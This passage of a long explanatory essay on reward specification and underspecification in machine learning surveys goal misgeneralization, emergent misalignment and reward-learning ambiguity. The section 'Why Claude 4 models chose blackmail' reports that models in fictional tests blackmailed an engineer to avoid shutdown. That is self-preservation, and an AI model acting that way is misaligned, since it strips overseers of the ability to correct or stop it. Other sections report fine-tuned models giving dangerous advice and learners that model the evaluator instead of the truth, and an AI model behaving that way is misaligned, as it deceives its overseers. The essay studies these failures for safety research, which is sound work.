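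These arguments deliberately consider the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation is unlikely. They worry that a method that works for human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Still, they start by looking for a strategy that works whatever the model turns out to be like and end up looking for a learner with a suitable bias.

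*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of the code's correctness, and the two will differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

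The theorem depends on this indifference, but the steep preferences that Mingard and colleagues found in small networks suggest that real training is far from indifferent. The theorem also shows only that the dishonest solution is possible. In terms of the earlier weights, correct labels leave the evaluation simulator with some weight, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it is 0.60 or 0.0001.

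A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every fully capable agent then simulates the evaluator. A more suitable bias can't help, because the honest solution no longer fits the feedback, just as "prefer faithful" no longer fitted the hurried judge's verdicts.

### The reward as a tool for shaping the learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the strict standard because of how reward works in training. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the reward determines how training adjusts the network's weights, making certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained this way will probably not make reward its main goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish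 in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but its training has not given it any tendency to press the button.

Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers, even though it selects for systems that get a lot of reward, because it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

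In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. A system that cared about high ratings for its diamond-making would search for errors in the rating procedure, so its designers would need a procedure without any. Turner is 95% confident that all rating procedures of this kind have such errors. A system that cared about diamonds would have no reason to exploit them. He therefore advises people to study how training shapes a system instead of looking for rewards that are safe to maximise. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* similarly argues that it is a mistake to demand values that people would be happy to see optimised arbitrarily hard.

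If Turner is right, the omitted-feature theorem has little bearing on systems trained by these methods, because they would not drive the reward to its maximum. A terrible outcome that would earn a very high reward does no harm if the learner never comes near it, in training or afterwards. Some training methods also leave a faulty reward in place and change what the model learns from it, which would make little sense if the model had to end up maximising that reward.

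But the reward still has to be designed carefully. Training reinforced the Lego arm's flip because the flip was rewarded, whether or not the arm cared about reward. In the red object example, the reward is underspecified. It fits both an agent that heads for the goal and one that heads for anything red, and Turner's argument doesn't let us predict which one training will produce. On his argument, the reward doesn't have to survive unlimited optimisation, but the specification still has to exclude the unintended solutions that training would find.

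Turner later added a note limiting the 2022 essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Some other algorithms are designed to find the maximum reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state and updates it until it yields the best policy, however remote the largest reward is. Turner thinks such guarantees are irrelevant to real agents, which can't try everything. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The strict standard also seems more reasonable for a system that generates thousands of candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest score, because the output is chosen by its score alone.

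Turner's argument is also less certain for language models. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pretraining would affect it. A pretrained model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before it receives any, so it may already contain computations about reward that later training could strengthen.

### The reward as evidence about the intention

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take a third position, in which the learner neither maximises the stated reward nor is merely shaped by it. The learner treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, and it works backwards from the reward they wrote:

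P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as types of terrain. The designer wrote the proxy w̃ for the training environment M̃, and φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following the proxy would encounter there. The product w·φ̃ is the score of the robot's training behaviour if w is the true reward. P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The divisor Z̃(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies the designer could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high score.

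In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and tests her reward only on maps with dirt, grass and a target. No proxy can lead the robot to lava on these maps, so the lava weight disappears from both the exponential and the divisor. If the lava weight is independent of the others in the prior, the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were before it saw the reward, and it should not take the designer's omission to mean that lava is harmless.

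Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1 and the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes nine steps.

| How the robot plans | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally (lava weight 0) | −5 | −9 | direct route |
| Uses the average over candidate rewards | −5 | −9 | direct route |
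| Uses the worst candidate reward | −15 | −9 | detour |

As the second row shows, the inference is not enough by itself, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average weight and ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which chooses the route that does best under the worst of the likely rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava, and its robot entered the lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It also did so in a harder version where no feature marked lava and the robot had only fifty numbers describing each cell. All the methods did worse when the reward used a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target cells, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

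These experiments show that the same reward can be adequate for one learner and disastrous for another. But the cautious learner needs accurate information about which environments the designer considered, and its assumptions about her mistakes must be roughly right. If lava had been on the best route in her test maps and she had overlooked the problem, the robot would have treated her reward as evidence that lava is harmless. Its prior must also include a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only simple rewards and environments, and that risk-averse planning avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

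*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each training environment instead of a single reward that works everywhere. The learner assumes that each of these rewards depends only on the true reward and its own environment, and combines them into one set of beliefs about the true reward.

The same approach could in principle help with the vault. "What is true" and "what a person would believe" explain the labels equally well, so a reporter that treated the labels as evidence could flag any case where the two gave different answers. But the direct translator would first have to be among the reporter's candidates, and nobody has a general way to put it there.

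### Choosing a standard

A useful standard can require more than success with one known learner but less than success with every possible one. A person can list the learners that might plausibly use the specification and call it adequate at level p if each of them reaches acceptable behaviour with at least that probability. Adequacy then depends on the learner least likely to behave acceptably. In the earlier example with invented weights, this would be the sampling learner, so excluding shortcuts A and B would not be enough.

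For someone who trains one summariser once and then leaves it alone, the list of learners might contain only the current training procedure with different random seeds. If they turn their comparisons into a reward model and expect stronger systems to train against it for years, the list should include much more thorough optimisers, and Krakovna and colleagues' warning applies in full. Adding learners to the list doesn't help with contracts the person can't judge. For those, they need either a reason to expect this learner's summaries to follow the truth rather than the person's likely verdict, or a way to check the summaries that doesn't depend on their unaided reading.

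## Finding out what a learner does where the specification is silent

The weights in the summarising example, such as 0.60 for "prefer short", were invented. A person can estimate a real learner's weights as in the earlier bracket example, by training it on data where two rules agree and testing it on cases where they conflict. The rule the learner follows in those cases is its default for that choice.

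### Measuring a default

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran this test on two GPT-3 models. Their prompts contained sixteen labelled examples. In one experiment the positive reviews were all of films and the negative ones all of restaurants, so a model could label by sentiment or by topic. They then tested the models on 1,200 reviews for which sentiment and topic implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often the answers matched each feature. A model with no preference would follow each half the time, but these models strongly favoured sentiment.

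For a model that someone trains, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the features that coincide with the intended one in the specification. In the summarising comparisons these include brevity and copied phrases, and perhaps which summary came first on the screen.
2. For each of them, build cases where it conflicts with the intended feature while everything else stays roughly equal. One such case sets a short unfaithful summary against a long faithful one that copies just as many phrases.
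3. Train the learner several times, changing only the random seed.
4. For each trained model, record how many of the conflict cases follow each feature.

The third step can answer two questions, depending on the training data. Training on only the 950 pairs in which the faithful summary is shorter shows what the learner prefers when the comparisons don't separate faithfulness from brevity. Training on all 1,000 shows whether the fifty conflicts are enough to change that preference. The second version must be tested on new conflict cases because the learner may have memorised the fifty.

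The person should keep each run's results separate. If the models follow brevity in 30% of conflicts on average, each model may do so 30% of the time, or three models in ten may always do so and the rest never. In the second case, the person could discard the bad models.

The number of runs limits what anyone can conclude. If one run in four went wrong, ten good runs in a row would still happen about one time in eighteen. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. Most of the evidence on language models comes from one or a few runs.

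A person can also measure how strong a default is by adding evidence against it until the behaviour changes. Si and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002. Averaged over their tasks, the model followed the feature they had chosen as a distractor, such as length or punctuation, in 30.5% of the cases where features conflicted. When they wanted the model to use that feature and added examples that supported only that feature, the share rose by 21.1 points, to about half. Adding a written explanation to each example raised it by 33.8 points. This model is several generations old and its preferences are only of historical interest, but the same measurement works on a current model.

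Si and colleagues also found that, with identical prompts on sentence-pair tasks, the older davinci model tended to favor shallow features, such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 favored meaning. A default measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same product line.

### What changes when only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues established retraining as a test for underspecification in a study first released in 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. They trained many copies of a model with small arbitrary differences, confirmed that all did equally well on held-out data, and then compared them on stress tests, which are built so that intended and unintended solutions give different answers.

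One case study used fifty image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It also used thirty fine-tuned versions of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
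|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The fifty ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A model's held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. The spread was much smaller on the brightness test and on ObjectNet. The larger model was far more accurate than the ResNets on every test, but its accuracy on the contrast test varied more than theirs.

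The second case study is closer to a conflict between two named features. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. The hundred resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The researchers repeated this for many professions and correlated the gap between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. Among the hundred models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21).

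A developer who trained only one of these models could have ended up anywhere in that range. The seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning both mattered. D'Amour and colleagues think their spreads are underestimates, because they mostly changed only the seed. Developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size and how they set the initial weights, and each could lead the model to a different solution.

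### A default that every run shares

Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement between them does little to rule it out. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player tries to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Runs with several random seeds all settled on this unintended solution, although going for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training.

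This default was weak. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze where cheese always lay in the top right corner, the agent kept using the location until the cheese was spread over quite a large area near the corner. Two defaults that look alike in a yes-or-no test can therefore need very different amounts of correction.

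CoinRun also shows why a conflict test needs a baseline. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it on the way to the end, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player would collect an invisible coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The difference is not clear evidence of a preference for coins, because the paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

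### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the most studied default of this kind in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests with answers that contained security flaws, which the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. The training data held nothing about history, medicine or personal advice, so a model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise unchanged would have fitted the data perfectly. But the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

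*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original study, about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the better estimate of what the model does by default. The model usually answered normally on both sets, so it mostly followed the narrow solution.

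*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither of the original study's two controls, secure code and insecure code requested for educational purposes, produced the effect. The second control kept the flawed code and changed only the reason for requesting it, which suggests that the model had generalised from the apparent malice of the answers.

A later result weakens that control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 4.5% to 7.3% in three runs on the educational data, compared with 1.8% to 4.3% in three runs on the insecure code at the same stage of training. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the educational data may not be worse than the insecure code, but it was clearly not harmless in these runs.

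The effect also depends heavily on the learner. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each. They counted a model as affected only if the insecure version was significantly less aligned than the secure one, which separates the effect of the flaws from any loss of alignment caused by fine-tuning in general. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it with only one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, having found lower alignment after insecure training in all four of the large models it tested. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the rate reaches about 50% on GPT-4.1.

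Whether the training data are adequate also depends on how long the model trains. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model, the model had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of forty steps, and its alignment on other topics was still intact. That alignment declined later, so the same data were adequate for a model stopped at step 8 but not for one stopped at step 40.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced the default to something the model had before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly and predicted whether a model would show it. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code makes an existing character more active, so the model also answers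 in that character when the prompt has nothing to do with code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of these characters. The documents most closely linked to the patterns were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. The stories may well have supplied the character, but the format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect whether the model adopts it.

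If defaults are partly in place before fine-tuning, it may be possible to predict them without retraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning, and from that could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. This would take far less compute than 59 runs, though someone would still have to choose the questions.

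### Why Claude 4 models chose blackmail

Anthropic faced the same problem in its own products. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
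- The model had generalised badly from some other part of its training, such as the training for capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The first would be misspecification, and the third is the model falling back on a default where the specification is silent. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the behavior largely to the third. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, without the autonomous tool use involved in the blackmail scenario. They suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting like the AIs in the science fiction it had learned from.

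In the safety training, "the AI in this conversation" and "Claude" had normally been the same character. In one test, the researchers separated the two by giving the AI randomly chosen names, using a scenario about sabotaging cancer research instead of the blackmail one. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under those names than under its own, as if its good behaviour were partly tied to the name. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so detachment from the trained character explains only part of the misbehaviour.

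They also tried to change the default behaviour directly. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a base model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them about blackmail. The model then misbehaved less often in the test scenarios, even though the later training was unchanged. This shows that pretraining-style text can shift the behaviour, but not that such text caused it, because a remedy can work on a problem that has another cause.

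To rule out the first two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the extra documents. If reinforcement learning had caused the problem, it should have made alignment worse. But these runs used a smaller model and only environments aimed at harmlessness. The results are reasonable evidence against the first explanation and rather weak evidence against the second, which is about training for other purposes.

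On this evidence, the third explanation still seems most likely to me, mainly because the training data did have a gap and filling it helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, the model improved faster in the test scenarios, even though the exercises never required a tool.

### Features nobody thought to separate

The main weakness of conflict tests is that each compares only the features its designer had in mind. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It took the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

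*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the test in a simpler maze, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents. Most agents again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent could learn to find the yellow line in either grid, and which one it used was arbitrary. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly.

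The first test did not separate red from green, understandably, since people see yellow as one colour. Its result suggested that agents would also choose the gem over a green line, but many did not. Even the new explanation is incomplete, as an agent's preference between red and green accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. In a further set of 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several with habits that no other agent shared. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but was otherwise perfectly competent.

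In CoinRun, the coin always lay beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall instead of moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The test distinguished between those two rules, but they could run it only because someone had noticed the wall.

The same weakness affects the tests for emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, its misalignment stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few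 hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found the same kind of problem after following the insecure code with up to 10,000 harmless conversations.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed the question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational insecure code became misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes. The original control had seemed aligned partly because nobody had tested it with such prompts.

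In terms of the earlier weights, a conflict test estimates how heavy "prefer short" is compared with "prefer faithful". It doesn't estimate the weights of rules that nobody listed, and those rules can still make a sampling learner fail half the time. Passing many tests gives limited assurance about behavior on others, because D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related. Training a model to fix a failure can also make the test that found it less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test and reduced the blackmail rate to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

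Some methods can reveal a problem before anyone has identified the feature causing it. One is to give several retrained models the same unlabelled inputs from the intended setting and look at where they disagree. Pairs of ResNets trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs of the same kinds of object. The disagreements show which inputs to examine, and finding them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But this method would have missed the CoinRun problem, because all those agents ran to the right.

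Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training, as Wang and colleagues did, needs only one run and can reveal a default that every run shares. Someone still has to recognise what a pattern means and guess when it will affect behaviour. For the summariser, the easiest way to find new candidates is probably to read its output on a few dozen contracts, note anything odd, and build the next conflict test from that. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, likewise expect stress testing to take repeated rounds because the requirements and the world keep changing.

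## What demonstrations and preference comparisons convey

A person who knows which unintended rule a learner favours can try to exclude it with demonstrations, which are examples of the intended behaviour to imitate, or with preference comparisons, which also show the learner something the person rejected. Suppose the person writes 100 demonstrations for the summariser, all of them faithful and under 60 words long. "Write faithful summaries" and "write summaries under 60 words" both fit all 100, and would also fit another hundred of the same kind. A single comparison in which the person chooses a 200-word faithful summary over a 40-word unfaithful one contradicts "prefer shorter summaries".

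That comparison also fits "prefer long", which only the short demonstrations count against, and "prefer faithful, then short", which nothing so far contradicts. A learner that allows for mistakes also won't drop "prefer short" after one contrary comparison. A demonstration could have helped too, if the person had written a long summary where a shorter, unfaithful one was possible. The choice of cases can therefore matter as much as the choice between demonstrations and comparisons. But the two forms also differ in what they could convey with unlimited data.

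### What demonstrations leave open

A learner can copy demonstrations or infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the aim by looking for a reward function that explains the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that people often prefer this to copying when the system has to outperform the person, work in a new environment or be interpretable. But demonstrations show only what someone did in the situations they met, and many reasons could have produced the same actions. Even a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

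*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward a learner could not detect with any amount of data. One such change adds rewards that later cancel out. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers. A different reward gives 5 points for picking up a parcel and 5 for delivering it, and subtracts 5 if the robot puts the parcel down anywhere else. A delivered parcel earns 10 points under both rewards, so the same behaviour is best under both (ignoring discounting, which makes later rewards count for slightly less). No number of demonstrations can therefore show whether the person values having the robot hold parcels as an end in itself.

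In general, the person or learner can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. Whatever the robot gains on entering a state it pays back on leaving, so its total changes only by the number for the state where it started. This is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

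Demonstrations by a perfect expert leave much more of the reward undetermined. An action the expert never takes could be slightly worse than the chosen one or catastrophic. In situations the expert never reaches, the reward is almost unconstrained, except that reaching them must not be better than what the expert did. For example, a driver who never skids doesn't show a learner how to recover from a skid. An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones and the learner knows exactly how a mistake's frequency depends on its severity. The learner can then infer how bad an action is from how often the expert takes it.

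### Separating goals from mistakes

Usually nobody knows how a person's mistakes arise, so the learner has to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. They assume the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, but any reward still fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

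Suppose the person's demonstrations are faithful, except that one in ten omits an important exception. At least four pairs explain them equally well:

| What the person wants | How they act on it | What a system that pursued this goal well would write |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | Competently, with occasional slips | Faithful summaries without the slips |
| Exactly the summaries they wrote | Perfectly | The same summaries, slips included |
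| The opposite of what they wrote | By always choosing the worst option | Something as unlike their summaries as possible |
| Nothing in particular | From fixed habit | Anything |

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of goal and planner. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three explanations add hardly anything to that minimum. For the second, a short program can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that reasonable explanation also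 gives a pair of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

A system that picked the wrong pair could do great harm. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the maximum under some reward that fits the behaviour.

The argument is partly informal, because simplicity again depends on the description language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. It also concerns only simplicity. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people which it can't obtain from observing behaviour. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions. Human writing contains many of these judgements about irrationality, so a language model pretrained on it may well favour the first explanation in the table. The person would then be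 relying on the learner's inductive bias, and a different learner might interpret the same demonstrations differently. A learner that only copies the demonstrations avoids this problem, but it also copies the slips.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a learner needs an assumption about how verdicts depend on what the person values. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each output a reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

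P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the person chooses each half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on comparisons as logistic regression on these differences in reward.

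The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the verdicts it predicts. If people only compare summaries of the same text, that number can vary from text to text. This makes no difference to a system that has to write the best summary of each text. But a publisher who wanted to hold back every summary below a certain score couldn't rely on scores learned this way, since a poor summary of one text might score higher than a good summary of another. The scale can be ambiguous too. Many versions of the formula multiply the rewards by a number β that represents how consistently the person chooses. If β is unknown, doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same verdicts.

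Inconsistency in a person's comparisons can help a system learn how much they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose a person always ranks a good outcome above a fair one and a fair one above a poor one. The rewards could be 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 0. An even chance of a good or a poor outcome is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than a certain fair outcome under the first set of rewards and worse under the second. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes can't show which set is right, because both give the same ranking. If the person instead chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose fair over poor 73% of the time under the first set and 88% under the second, so enough repeated comparisons would distinguish the two.

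In practice, though, people judge most pairs only once, so the learner has to estimate such frequencies from other pairs that it treats as similar. The verdict also doesn't include the reason for it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if many of the better responses are polite or detailed, the model may reward politeness or detail even where it is irrelevant. If the rejected outputs are all obviously bad, the comparisons may teach format but not subtle truthfulness, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. For the summariser, a useful rejected summary would be fluent and short but get one important fact wrong.

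### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues rank sources of data by which rewards each fails to distinguish. One source is less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other does, and some that the other doesn't. The table gives their results for unlimited data from a single environment, assuming that people behave exactly as the learner's model predicts. The last column is about finding the best policy for that same environment.

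| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, of any length | Only changes to impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Credits that cancel, and changes to steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Demonstrations with slips that are rarer the more they cost | The same, and shifts of reward between the chance outcomes of one action | Yes |
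| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the situations visited | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | In some environments, any change that preserves the order of single steps and keeps zero at zero | Not always |

Ambiguity increases from noisy comparisons to perfect demonstrations. Error-free comparisons don't fit this order in every environment, because they and demonstrations can each settle things the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources related in this way leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. They add that most sources have fairly similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

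Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same final behaviour. Perfect demonstrations reveal very little about the reward, but any reward that fits them is enough to behave well in the same environment, so a system that only needs to do that doesn't have to learn what the demonstrator valued. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and the reward is either 2 for the first and 0 for the second, or the reverse. The average is 1 in both cases, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. If the first outcome has a 90% chance in the new environment, the action is worth 1.8 under one reward and 0.2 under the other. A direct preference comparison between the two outcomes would have shown which reward was correct.

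Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward can depend on an action's outcome, demonstrations in one environment leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently. They also warn that calling a difference between rewards "harmless" assumes training finds the best policy. Practical algorithms often settle on a worse one, and two rewards with the same best policy may have different second-best policies.

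Some ambiguities that hardly matter for summaries can be disastrous for longer tasks. For tasks with many steps, people usually compare stretches of equal length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that, under the standard model of preference, these comparisons may fail to identify a reward equivalent to the true one when some runs can be longer than others. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between stretches of equal length, but the robot now receives 1 for each step, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

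### Comparing feedback types on a limited budget

With little data, the order can reverse. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations and preference comparisons with corrections, in which a person improves on something the robot did, and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot part-way. It simulates a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, and measures how large a range of rewards still fits the feedback in a small grid world.

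With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest range of rewards, and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A demonstration rules out many rewards at once because, if the teacher is perfect, it beats every alternative from the same starting point. A comparison rules out only the rewards that rank one particular pair the wrong way round. But comparisons can cover any pair, including two bad outcomes that no expert would ever demonstrate. (Their test environments involve no chance, so the problem with gambles doesn't arise.)

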